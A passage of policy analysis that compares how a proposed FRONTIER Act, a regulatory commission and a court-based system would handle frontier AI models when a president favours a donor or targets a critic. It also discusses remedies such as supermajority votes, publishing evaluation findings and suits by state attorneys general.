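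No court could review the secretary's evidence unless he issued a final order, and he would not need to issue one. The bill lets courts consider whether the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but that exception may not cover the company's complaint that he had misused a valid power. Congress would receive a copy of the order by 4 October, so the president might face embarrassing questions, but he might think the delay was worth them.

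The company would do much better under the commission if it submitted the model by 1 September. The president's three allies would need an opposition vote to act, and they would have no legal ground to do so without a failed test. The 30 days would pass and the company could launch on time.

Under the court-based system, the agency would have no case if the evaluator had found no serious danger and the company had met its other duties. The main risk to the company would be an emergency power that let the agency impose a restriction before a judge ruled. The president might use that power to delay the company briefly, so Congress would have to limit the period before a ruling to a few days.

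### An ally's dangerous model

Now suppose the company's owner is one of the president's biggest donors. An independent evaluator finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to bypass, but the president wants the model on the market anyway.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the inspectors would have to warn the commerce secretary of a danger within 72 hours, but he could ignore the warning. State attorneys general who had asked for the inspectors' reports would also learn of the danger. They could sue if the company broke its duties to report and cooperate, but the bill does not appear to let them sue over the danger itself. If the federal government sued over the same violations, the states' cases would have to stop while the federal case was pending. A Justice Department friendly to the company could therefore protect it by bringing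 its own case and pursuing it slowly.

The commission would fail too, because the president's three allies on it could withhold the votes needed to stop the model, and the company could then launch after 30 days. In the court system, the agency could decide not to sue. The limits in both designs would therefore protect the president's ally as well as the critic.

Congress could reduce this problem by giving more weight to a failed independent test. For example, a model that failed might have to stay off the market until four of the five commissioners voted to release it. The president's three allies could not then release the donor's model on their own, or hold back a critic's model that had passed. But this would give great power to whoever ran the tests. If the test was wrong, or the president controlled the testers, two commissioners could keep a harmless model off the market.

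Publishing the evaluator's findings would help under any of these systems. If the findings showed that a model was dangerous, customers might refuse to use it, and if it later caused a disaster, the company could hardly claim it hadn't known of the danger. Publication and liability would do more to counter leniency toward an ally than harsh treatment of a critic, because no official would have to act.

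Congress could also let state attorneys general ask a federal court to temporarily halt a model that failed an independent evaluation. It would have to give them the right to sue the company directly, because in 2023 the Supreme Court made it hard for states to force federal officials to enforce the law. Attorneys general are politicians too, and some would want to sue a company because it supported the other party. Requiring a failed evaluation first would limit such suits, and sending every case to one court would prevent contradictory orders. If the evaluation was wrong, the company would still lose sales until the judge ruled.
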